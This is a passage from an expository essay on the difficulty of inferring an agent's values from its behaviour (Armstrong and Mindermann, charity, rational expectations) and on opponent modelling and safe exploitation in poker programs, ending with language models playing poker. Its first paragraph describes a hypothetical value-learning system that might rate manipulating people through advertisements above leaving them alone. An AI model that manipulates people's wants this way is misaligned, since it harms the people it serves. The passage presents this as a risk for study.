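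Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The same purchases fit at least two explanations. The buyers may be rational throughout and want the products once they have seen the advertisements, or they may want what they always wanted, with the advertisements overriding their judgment. A system that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may calculate a higher expected score for manipulating people than for leaving them alone, provided that the new wants are easy enough to satisfy.

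### Why simplicity does not break the tie

It is not very surprising that an observer learns nothing without making assumptions. Similar "no free lunch" theorems apply to other kinds of learning, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 93, but adding two each time is a simpler rule than any that gives 93. The planner that ignores Alice's reward function seems like the kind of contrived explanation that Occam's razor should rule out.

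A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for any policy, three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are among the simplest compatible with it by this measure.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts by rote |
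| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action her policy picks, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action her policy picks, 0 for any other | She wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails |

Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than a million bits, or the policy would have a shorter program too. Adding a few lines to the policy's program gives a program for any of the degenerate pairs. These pairs are therefore not much longer than a million bits, and so not much longer than the simplest compatible pair.

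Reversing the reward function is even easier. For any planner p, define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the sensible account of Alice is that she wants money and pursues it with certain human weaknesses. There is then a compatible account in which she wants to lose money and pursues that aim so perversely that she usually wins. It costs only the few extra symbols needed to write two negations.

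Even if a difference of a few symbols is enough for Occam's razor to favour the account without negations, it is not obvious which account that is. Engineers often describe a goal as a cost to keep low instead of a reward to keep high, and a program that stores costs and picks the lowest is no longer than one that stores rewards and picks the highest. Suppose an observer found that the shortest program for Alice's behaviour contained a list of numbers and an instruction to pick the lowest. The observer could not tell from the program's length whether the numbers were costs that she sensibly avoids or rewards that she irrationally avoids.

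Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Penalizing slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy once for every available action, but not against the indifferent planner, which consults it only once. A small change also makes the greedy planner nearly as fast. Limiting the complexity of the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is the simplest possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then spread the complexity between the two by treating Alice as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

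Physicists also have rival theories that no evidence can separate. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory. That hardly matters in physics, because both theories predict the same orbits. The choice between accounts of Alice's preferences does matter, because someone acting on her behalf will do opposite things depending on which account they accept.

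A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One explanation is that they would rather not depend on coffee and drink it out of weakness, so a helper who accepted this would hide the coffee. Another is that they would want heroin if they tried it and abstain by mistake, which would lead a helper to supply it. Each explanation can fit everything the person does if the observer combines it with a suitable account of their irrationality.

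### How much depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language. One could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of Alice and every other account takes a billion symbols. In that language, Occam's razor would select the sensible account. The lengths of the shortest programs in any two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long.

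In most scientific uses, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, because a theory that predicts badly soon loses any advantage the language gave it. But compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so observing more behaviour never removes the advantage.

Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which the conversions in the proof add at most a small number of symbols, c. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. Picking the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison, and reversing a reward function takes a minus sign. A language that gave the sensible account of Alice a very short name would need a good deal of human psychology built into it, so an observer who chose that language for simplicity would already be making an assumption about people.

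People may do something like this in practice. "She wants the money but she's too trusting" is easy to understand, and it can be so short in English only because speaker and listener already share an elaborate understanding of wanting and trusting, which nobody has managed to write out as a program.

A more serious weakness is that c could be large, as one referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted version pointed out when asking for an upper bound. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as probable as another. Showing that a degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest therefore establishes little unless c is very small. If the sensible account were the simplest, a preference for simplicity might still select it over the degenerate pairs.

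The case against Occam's razor therefore depends on the sensible account being noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible account contains information about people's biases. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible account of these people has to separate what they wanted from the effect of an irrelevant number, give the size of that effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate accounts contain almost no such information, because they imply that the agent either never makes a mistake or makes the same one at every step.

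They also argue that the extra information can't all be hidden in the behaviour, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. In one study, American and Indian subjects explained the same actions in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries, their subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So any account that separates Alice's wants from her errors depends partly on who wrote it.

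These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. A sensible account can be extremely complex and still give the shortest description of Alice's policy, because the policy is extremely complex too. If her brain contains something like a set of goals and a separate process that pursues them, describing both might be the shortest way to describe what she does. If it doesn't, the shortest program probably won't divide into wants and errors at all. Nobody knows enough about brains to say which is right, but the argument from reversal doesn't depend on the answer, because the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one in either case.

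### False beliefs inside the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's setup does not represent the agent's beliefs separately. The planner includes false beliefs, along with other failings like forgetfulness and short-sightedness. For example, a planner might be "call if calling has the higher expected reward, assuming that the chance of winning is q", with each value of q giving a different planner. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and calling costs 50. An Alice who wants money and puts her chance of winning at one half then behaves just like one who wants to lose money and puts it at one sixth. The same is true of any two values of q that add up to two thirds, because both Alices then favour the same action by the same number of chips.

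A person whose beliefs are reversed behaves much like the contrary planner, which does the opposite of what would serve the agent's aim. If Alice always believes Bob's bluffs and never believes his strong hands, she can want money very much and still lose it as reliably as someone who is trying to lose it.

False beliefs about Bob's cards can hardly explain why Alice would turn down free chips, but false beliefs about other things could. She might think the chips are counterfeit, or that refusing them will get her twice as many later. Take any policy, and any values that rank some outcomes above others. Suppose the agent believes that the action her policy picks always leads to the best outcome, and that any other action leads to the worst. The policy is then a perfectly rational way to pursue those values. So an observer who assumes that Alice is rational, but is willing to attribute any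 belief to her, can still explain everything she does by almost any set of values.

Rawat and Rust's count of unknowns, in their survey of August 2026, shows the same problem in numbers. The agent they describe maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs, so it has no irrational planner to hide behind. Write |S| for the number of states, meaning the situations the agent can be in, and |A| for the number of actions. The unknowns then number

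1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

while a complete record of the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. The 1 is the discount factor, which measures how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones. The middle term counts the rewards, after the observer has fixed the reward of one action in each state as a reference point. The last term counts the beliefs: for each state and action, the agent assigns a probability to each state that might come next.

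For Alice's three hands and two actions, this gives 1 + 3 + 18 = 22 unknowns. Her policy supplies three numbers, the probabilities that she calls with each hand. The formula overstates the difficulty a little, because probabilities add up to one and so each set of three beliefs contains only two free numbers. That leaves 12 beliefs and 16 unknowns in total. The formula also assumes that the observer already knows one reward in each state. Without that assumption, there would be 19 unknowns.

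Most of the unknowns are beliefs. With 100 states and two actions, there are 100 unknown rewards and 19,800 unknown beliefs. This is why economists who study choices over time usually make their strongest assumptions about what people believe.

### The dispute over non-human Alice

People work out each other's motives every day, but Armstrong argues in the "non-human Alice" instalment of *Figuring out what Alice wants* that they can do so only because they share assumptions about one another. Without those assumptions, Alice could want Bob and still flirt with nobody, play to win and tell her friends that she needs the cash. Armstrong calls such agents "perfectly plausible" and says they just don't match our models of what humans are like.

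This Alice is not very plausible, because she would need an extraordinary set of delusions or compulsions. But an observer who dismisses her for that reason is relying on knowledge of human minds that doesn't come from Alice's behaviour. Armstrong is hopeful because people's models of one another are similar. They usually agree about who is angry, for example, and that drink impairs judgment. A program could therefore borrow these shared assumptions instead of deriving them from first principles, so Armstrong concludes that learning values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

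A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* asked why learning how people infer each other's values should be easier than learning the values directly. Armstrong replied that the rules of inference would apply to everyone, whereas learning one person's values reveals nobody else's. The commenter accepted that this might save work, but saw no progress on the underlying difficulty, because the rules are also in people's heads and an observer has to infer them from behaviour. That makes them "just as unidentifiable" as the values, the commenter argued. Armstrong conceded that inferring the rules is no easier than inferring the values, but did not think either task was hopeless.

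The commenter seems to be right that the theorem applies to people's judgments of each other as much as to their other behaviour. A contrary planner could have produced the statement "Alice wants the money". But the objection is limited, because a program can learn to predict what people would say about Alice's motives, just as it predicts their other behaviour, without separating their wants from their errors. It needs an assumption only when it treats what they say as true. Armstrong's proposal therefore replaces many assumptions about particular motives with one large one, that people are mostly right about each other.

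Armstrong had also argued in that first reply that human values "don't exist in the world" for anyone to discover, and that how people model each other's values partly defines those values. The commenter objected that someone may believe a friend has one set of values, then conclude after more thought that the friend has another. A program that copied the first judgment would copy the mistake. When asked what it means for the friend to "actually" have the second set, the commenter could only roughly define it as the values one would attribute to the friend after long reflection and with good information. Armstrong's view makes it hard even to describe a widely shared misjudgment of Alice. Most people would probably say that everyone could be wrong about her, and if they are right, Armstrong's definition leaves something out.

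People often imagine a situation and label some of the outcomes as better than others. By the end of the exchange, Armstrong was proposing to look for these labels inside the brain rather than rely on behaviour alone. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what an observer can infer from a policy. The commenter doubted that neuroscience was close to ready, and noted that somebody would still have to decide which labels count. For example, when Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain presumably contains labels for his preferences as well as her own.

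### Holding one side fixed

Philosophers of language faced a similar circular problem decades earlier. To know what a speaker's sentence means, an interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes, and to know what the speaker believes, the interpreter needs to know what the sentence means. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, explains that Davidson's solution was to find "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". This method is the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are consistent with one another (coherence) and mostly true (correspondence). Davidson considered charity necessary because interpreting someone at all means finding them largely reasonable.

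An observer who applies charity to Alice assumes that she believes roughly what the evidence supports. Only one of Bob's 990 possible hands beats her four tens, so on this assumption she expects to win. If she calls, the observer infers that she wants money.

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) considered a broader problem: how to work out a man's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from every physical fact about him, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. These facts cover much more than the policy of the man, whom Lewis called Karl, but Lewis thought they would not yield his attitudes without further principles. One principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to make sense of what he does. Another, Lewis's own version of charity, requires them to be ones that a person with Karl's history and evidence could reasonably have.

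The requirement that Alice's attitudes make sense of her actions excludes two of the degenerate pairs. An Alice who wants nothing has no reason to do anything, and the anti-greedy Alice is irrational at every step. The requirement does not exclude the greedy Alice, who wants to do exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. To exclude her, the interpreter also needs a view about which desires a person could reasonably have.

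Charity gives a poor answer when Alice has made a mistake. If she wants money but folds because Bob's confidence has frightened her, an interpreter who insists that her beliefs fit the evidence will conclude that she wants to lose, while one who insists that her desires are ordinary will conclude that she has misjudged the odds. Both interpreters are being charitable, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one kind of charity to the other. If her cards are hidden, they also can't say what she ought to believe, because they don't know what evidence she had. Philosophers in this tradition largely accept that some ambiguity will remain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the thesis of indeterminacy is that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what a person means and believes.

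Economists often use a stricter, more numerical kind of charity called rational expectations, which assumes that the agent's beliefs equal the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from data about the world instead of from the agent. In the example with three hands, this removes all the beliefs from the list of unknowns. If the observer also assumes a discount factor, three rewards remain to be found, and the policy supplies exactly three numbers. Rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call "a strong identifying assumption", is attractive because it removes so many unknowns.

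An observer who wrongly assumes that people know the true odds will mistake errors of belief for tastes. Suppose Alice cares only about money and would win 60 per cent of the time if she called, but thinks she would win only 30 per cent of the time. Calling costs 50 chips and is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is at least one third, so she folds. An observer who assumes that she knows the true odds has to attribute the fold to her values. If the explanation is that she enjoys seeing Bob take the pot, the enjoyment must be worth at least 67 chips to her. The observer will then predict that she would still fold if told the true odds, when in fact she would call.

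Hidden information makes the assumption hard even to apply. Suppose Alice has a strong hand half the time and a weak hand the other half, and she wins 90 per cent of showdowns with the strong hand and 10 per cent with the weak one. An observer who never sees her cards will find that she would win half her showdowns if she always called, and may conclude that she believes she has a 50 per cent chance of winning every hand. That figure is the correct average, but Alice sees her cards and never believes her chance is 50 per cent. If a hand happens only once, there may be no frequency to estimate.

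The rewards may be wrong even if the beliefs are correct. The calculation depends on knowing the reward of one action in each state, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong guess about that reward produces wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly. In their extreme case, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. These rewards always fit the behaviour exactly, much as the greedy pair does, but leave out whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The error may appear only when circumstances change and the agent does something that the estimated rewards did not predict.

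Armstrong and Mindermann recommend making what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about the agent's reward or rationality that behaviour alone cannot establish. Charity and rational expectations are examples, but others can be much more specific. One might assume that the last digits of a social security number should not affect what a person pays for wine, that people's choices are weaker evidence of their values when they are drunk, or that abstaining from heroin isn't a mistake. An observer could combine many of these assumptions and learn the rest from data. Alice could then be wrong about the odds in the ways people usually are, but not about everything.

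This is the most flexible of the three approaches, and probably the closest to what people do. But somebody has to choose the assumptions, and the disagreements over Allais's lotteries and between American and Indian subjects suggest that different people would choose differently. People are also bad at seeing their own biases, so an observer can't rely on Alice to say which of her choices were mistakes. And if an assumption is wrong, the observer may not find out. Someone who assumes that confident opponents never intimidate Alice will conclude that she likes to lose, and every hand she folds will fit that conclusion.

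## What poker programs learn about an opponent

In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer starts out knowing Alice's whole policy. A real observer has to estimate the policy first, and hidden cards make even that difficult. Poker programmers have worked on this problem for decades. They call their estimate of another player's strategy (the game theory term for a policy) an opponent model.

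A poker program can play well without a model of its opponent. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each throw a third of the time. It breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A program that could predict the rock would play paper and win. Exploiting an opponent means departing from the equilibrium to profit from their mistakes.

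### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to analyse by hand. The deck is a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each of the two players puts one dollar in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays out of play. The first player either bets another dollar or checks, which means passing without a bet. If she bets, the second player can call by matching the dollar, or fold and give up the pot. If she checks, he can also check, which ends the betting, or he can bet a dollar, and then she must call or fold. If neither player folds, there is a showdown, and the higher card wins the pot. If either player folds, neither sees the other's card.

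Suppose Alice plays first, holds the King and bets. Bob is equally likely to hold the Queen or the Jack. Alice sees his card only if he calls. Here are two strategies Bob might follow.

| | Choosy Bob | Careless Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of calling with the Queen | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of calling with the Jack | 0 | 1/4 |
| Share of Alice's bets that end in a fold | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Share that end with Bob showing the Queen | 1/4 | 1/8 |
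| Share that end with Bob showing the Jack | 0 | 1/8 |

Both Bobs fold to three quarters of Alice's bets, so she can't tell them apart by counting folds. She has to use the cards Bob shows when he calls.

The difference affects how she should play a Jack. If she checks and folds to any bet, she always loses her first dollar. If she bluffs by betting, she wins one dollar when Bob folds and loses two when he calls. Suppose both Bobs always call with the King. Choosy Bob then folds to a quarter of her bluffs, and she loses an average of 1.25 dollars per bluff. Careless Bob folds to three eighths of them, and she loses an average of 0.875 dollars. So she should bluff against careless Bob and check against choosy Bob.

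### The likelihood of a hand

Early programs ignored folded hands. The program in *Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 1999) learned how opponents bet with different cards only from hands that reached a showdown. Its designers expected this to bias the estimates but had not worked out how. The bias can be severe. In Kuhn poker, a program that counted Bob's responses to bets only when it saw his card would estimate his folding rate as zero.

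Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes' Bluff*, showed how to use both kinds of hand. Write β for a strategy that Bob might be following, D for his private cards, Bᵢ for his i-th action, and hᵢ for the public cards and bets at that point. The probability of a complete hand is then

P(hand | β) = (chance of the cards) × (program's own action probabilities) × ∏ β(Bᵢ | D, hᵢ)

The shuffle doesn't depend on Bob's strategy, and the program knows its own. The first two factors are therefore the same for every β that the program compares, and it can drop them. If the hand reaches a showdown, the program also knows D, so

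P(showdown hand | β) ∝ ∏ β(Bᵢ | D, hᵢ)

This is the product of the probabilities that the strategy gives to each of Bob's actions with the cards he turned out to have. If either player folds, the program doesn't learn D. It has to work out the same product for every hand D′ that Bob could have held, given the cards it can see, and add the results:

P(folded hand | β) ∝ Σ ∏ β(Bᵢ | D′, hᵢ), summed over D′

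In the Kuhn example, Bob acts only once, so each product has one factor. The sum for a fold is (1 − 1/2) + (1 − 0) = 3/2 for choosy Bob and 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2 for careless Bob. Because the sums are equal, a program that uses Bayes's rule and starts by assigning the two equal probability will still do so after any number of folds. If Bob then calls and shows the Queen, the likelihoods are 1/2 for choosy Bob and 1/4 for careless Bob, so the probability of choosy Bob rises to two thirds, but it falls to zero if he ever shows the Jack.

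The program multiplies the likelihoods of successive hands, which assumes that Bob's strategy stays the same from hand to hand. Southey and colleagues called this unrealistic, but thought it sensible to solve the simpler problem first.

### Two hundred hands

A program cannot consider every possible strategy, so Southey and colleagues had theirs draw 1,000 at random from a prior distribution at the start of each match and update the probability of each strategy after every hand. The program could choose its own play in three ways: by maximizing its average winnings over all 1,000 strategies, weighted by their probabilities (Bayesian best response), by responding only to the most probable strategy, or by picking one at random according to the probabilities and responding to that (Thompson's response).

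Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that a player's expected winnings against a range of possible strategies are the same as against their average. A program can therefore replace 1,000 possible strategies with a single average one. If Alice thinks the two Bobs are equally likely, she can treat them as a single Bob who calls with the Queen three times in eight. Bluffing with the Jack against this Bob loses 1.0625 dollars on average, halfway between her losses of 1.25 and 0.875 against the two Bobs, so she should check.

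Most of the tests used Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards, two rounds of betting, and one shared card that appears between the rounds. The prior treated every decision separately and was centred on folding, calling and raising equally often. Treating decisions separately would not work in Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ game states. A program will almost never meet the same situation twice, so it has to predict what an opponent will do from what they did in other situations. An expert therefore reduced strategies to ten numbers. Five described the opponent's habits, such as how often they bluffed or set traps, and the other five described how the opponent thought the program played.

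Those last five numbers are beliefs of a kind, but the program used them only to generate strategies. It didn't need to check whether a real opponent held such beliefs, as long as one of the strategies predicted the opponent's play.

Each match lasted 200 hands, and the results are averages over 1,000 matches of Leduc and 280 of Texas hold'em. In Leduc, the Bayesian programs beat opponents drawn from their own prior by a clearly larger margin than Vexbot did. Vexbot was a leading program of the time that modelled opponents by counting how often they took each action. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that opponents drawn from a program's own prior are the easiest for it to model. In Texas hold'em, the Bayesian program and Vexbot did about equally well, though the Bayesian program had a small advantage late in the match.

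When the Leduc programs played an equilibrium strategy, one of the 1,000 sampled strategies dominated the rest in fewer than 20 hands. This doesn't show that the program had identified its opponent, because the true strategy was almost certainly not in the sample. The program had assigned a high probability to the sampled strategy that fit best. Southey and colleagues note that with a larger sample, one strategy would take longer to dominate.

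Vexbot did slightly worse than the Bayesian programs against the equilibrium player because its counts could add up to a model that no real strategy could produce. After the opponent had a run of strong hands, for example, Vexbot could predict that the opponent would win every showdown. It would then fold in those situations and never see the cards that would have corrected the prediction. The Bayesian programs are less prone to this error because they consider only strategies that an opponent could follow, and an opponent who receives random cards can't always have the best hand.

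### Whether the model becomes correct

A program may not learn its opponent's strategy, however many hands it plays. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) calls a method consistent if its model approaches the true strategy of an unchanging opponent as the number of hands grows without limit. Sampled Bayesian best response is not consistent even in rock-paper-scissors, where both players see each other's move after every throw.

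The program models the opponent as a weighted average of the strategies in its sample. If none of those strategies plays rock more than 50 per cent of the time, the model can't give rock a probability above 50 per cent, even if the opponent plays it 80 per cent of the time.

Sampling strategies on every side of the true one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the opponent plays each throw a third of the time, and the program has sampled three strategies whose plain average is exactly that:

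| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

Over a long match, each throw comes up about equally often, so every three throws multiply a strategy's likelihood by roughly the product in the last column. After 300 throws, the strategy in the top row is more than 600 times as likely as its nearest rival. Bayes's rule concentrates the probability on the single strategy that fits best, not on a mixture, even though the opponent isn't playing that strategy. The program will keep throwing scissors and predicting a profit, but it will only break even. A large enough sample of strategies would include one close to the opponent's, but the number of samples required may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

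Ganzfried's method does without samples and searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. In the Kuhn example, let q and j be Bob's chances of calling with the Queen and the Jack. If he has shown the Queen n₁ times, shown the Jack n₂ times and folded n₃ times to bets that Alice made with the King, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

n₁ log q + n₂ log j + n₃ log[½(1 − q) + ½(1 − j)]

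In 800 such hands, choosy Bob would show about 200 Queens and no Jacks, and fold 600 times. The expression is then highest at q = 1/2 and j = 0, which are his true values. With 100 Queens, 100 Jacks and 600 folds, it is highest at q = 1/4 and j = 1/4, which are careless Bob's values.

Each term is the logarithm of a weighted sum of unknown probabilities. An expression of this kind is concave, which means that a program climbing uphill from any starting point cannot get stuck on a lower peak. In longer games, Bob may act several times in a hand, and multiplying his action probabilities together would spoil this property. Ganzfried therefore treats the probability of each whole sequence of Bob's actions as a single unknown, yᵣ. The program maximizes

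Σ (αᵣ − 1) log yᵣ + Σ log(Σ qᵣ yᵣ)

The first sum represents the prior, which has a setting αᵣ of at least 1 for each sequence. The second sum has one logarithm for each hand played. Inside each logarithm, the program adds up the sequences compatible with what it saw, weighting each by qᵣ to account for the chances of the cards. A showdown leaves one compatible sequence and a fold leaves several, as in *Bayes' Bluff*.

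This method is consistent only if the program keeps playing in ways that reveal enough about the opponent. The program must have a set of strategies whose results, taken together, would differ between any two possible opponents, and it must use each of them in a share of hands that does not shrink to zero.

A program can observe an opponent in every situation where he acts and still not learn his strategy if it doesn't see his cards. Ganzfried and Sun describe a game in which Alice always has a Queen and Bob has a King or a Jack. Each has put a dollar in the pot, and Bob bets either 10 dollars or 1. A straightforward Bob might bet 10 with the King and 1 with the Jack, while another Bob might do the opposite. If Alice always folds, she never sees Bob's cards. Either Bob bets 10 half the time, so she could play forever without finding out which one she faces. If she knew, she could win an average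 of 50 cents a hand from the straightforward Bob or 5 dollars from the other. If she mistook the straightforward Bob for the other, she would lose an average of 6 dollars a hand. She has to call sometimes to find out, but a program that always makes the most profitable play according to its current model may never call.

Collecting such information can require many hands and heavy losses. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) typically used 5 million hands to build models of existing poker programs. The most informative hands came from pairing each program with a trivial player that never folded, but called and raised equally often. In a real match, such a player would lose a great deal before learning anything useful. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) reduces these losses by having its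 program follow an equilibrium strategy while it collects observations, and start to exploit its opponents only after a set number of hands.

Ganzfried tested the consistent method in Kuhn poker against 100 opponents drawn at random from the prior. The program played first in 3,000 hands against each, and the rival methods sampled ten strategies per opponent. The table gives average expected winnings per hand at the end.

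| Way of playing | Dollars per hand |
|---|---|
| Perfect response to the opponent's true strategy | 0.576 |
| Consistent method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| Response to the most probable sampled strategy | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy for that opponent | 0.173 |

Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibrium strategies for the first player, and Ganzfried gave the equilibrium player an unfair advantage by picking the best one for each opponent. Even so, that player won less than a third as much as any of the programs that modelled the opponent. Consistency, meaning that a method eventually finds the opponent's true strategy, added much less than modelling did. Bayesian best response with only ten samples never finds the true strategy, but it earned 97 per cent of the maximum. Consistency may help more in bigger games, but in Kuhn poker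 a rough idea of an opponent's policy is enough to win most of the money available.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

A program that exploits its opponent can itself be exploited. Someone who plays paper because the other player usually plays rock will lose badly if that player switches to scissors. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result against the worst possible opponent falls below the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

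Johanson and colleagues showed how serious the problem is by computing best responses to models of seven poker programs and playing each response against all seven programs. One program, A60, was a failed experiment with large weaknesses. The table shows the results of three strategies in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against its toughest other opponent | Average over eight opponents |
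|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | 0 | +56 |

Johanson and colleagues' solution was the restricted Nash response, shown in the middle row. The program computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything, including the strategy that would hurt the program most. When p is 0, the program plays the ordinary equilibrium, and when p is 1, it plays a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for values of p between these extremes, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable can win more against the model. They also found that a program could become far less exploitable by giving up only a little of its profit.

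Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe a stricter standard, on which exploitation is safe only if the player still expects at least the value of the game. A player can meet this standard and still take some risks, because a match has many hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied strategies that track how much the player can risk and update that amount during the match. If Bob's mistakes have already given Alice an expected gain of two dollars above the value of the game, she can risk those two dollars on her model of him and still meet the standard over the whole match.

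These methods limit the danger by how they construct the program's response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead check the finished strategy. Their program looks for actions that the opponent takes clearly more or less often than an equilibrium player would, and builds a cautious model from those differences. It then computes a restricted response and calculates how much it would lose to the worst possible opponent. If the loss is above a fixed limit, the program discards the strategy before playing a hand.

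A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't make its expected loss exceed the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a rival method that used the same estimates but mixed a best response with equilibrium play had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for the checked strategy. The guarantee depends on searching the entire game for the most damaging opponent, and Li and Huang tested the method only in games small enough for such a search, such as Leduc.

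### Opponents who change their style

An opponent who knows someone is modelling them can take advantage of it. Ganzfried and Sun describe a player who starts very conservatively, waits for the other side to adjust, and then becomes aggressive. In Kuhn poker, Bob could begin by folding most of his Queens. Once Alice took him for careless Bob and started bluffing with every Jack, he could call with every Queen and King. She would then lose two dollars with each Jack instead of one.

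A player may make this change without having planned it from the start. Someone who is dealt bad cards for an hour will look cautious, and may then decide to use that reputation. An observer sees the same behaviour as when the caution was a trick all along.

Bob's early folds also show that a single hand can be misleading evidence of what someone wants. When he folds, he gives up money he might have won, because he believes that Alice is watching and wants to win more from her later. A strategy for the whole match could describe this, but a program that models each hand separately will make wrong predictions. If its model included Bob's aim of winning as much as possible over the evening, it might predict the trap. Safe exploitation is simpler and limits how much the program can lose to the trap.

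A program can do well by assuming that its opponents never change strategy, even though this is often false. Ganzfried and colleagues tested such a program in three-player Kuhn poker against a range of existing agents, some of which might have changed strategy during play. It kept six models, one for each opponent in each of the three positions the program could play. It won significantly more than all the other agents, including those playing exact equilibrium strategies. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a program that learned to exploit several kinds of hand-crafted opponent and remained competitive against equilibrium play. Neither result is much evidence of how these programs would perform against people who deliberately set traps. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) still count vulnerability to deceptive opponents among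 the main weaknesses of existing methods.

### Language models at the table

A language model can read the history of a match as text and describe its opponents in words, without a list of candidate strategies. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models available in early 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. Matches were split into separate runs of 100 hands, during which the models could read the full record of earlier hands.

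To speed up opponent modelling, the organizers revealed both players' cards after every hand, even when someone had folded. Each hand was then as informative as a showdown, which removed the difficulty that *Bayes' Bluff* set out to solve. An opponent could tell choosy Bob from careless Bob by their folds alone. The results therefore show how models play when both players' cards are always revealed afterwards, which rarely happens when people play poker.

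OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first, winning about 47 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing about 95. These results reflect both general poker skill and skill at reading opponents, so the ranking alone can't show how much the models learned about each other.

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, tried to measure the skills separately. Seven language models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands, and each received nine scores between 0 and 1. The score for opponent reading was based on how much a model changed its play from one opponent to another and how specific its written comments about them were. A panel of three other language models judged the comments. Grok 4 had the highest opponent-reading score, 0.46. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips by a wide margin but ranked fifth on the average of the nine scores.

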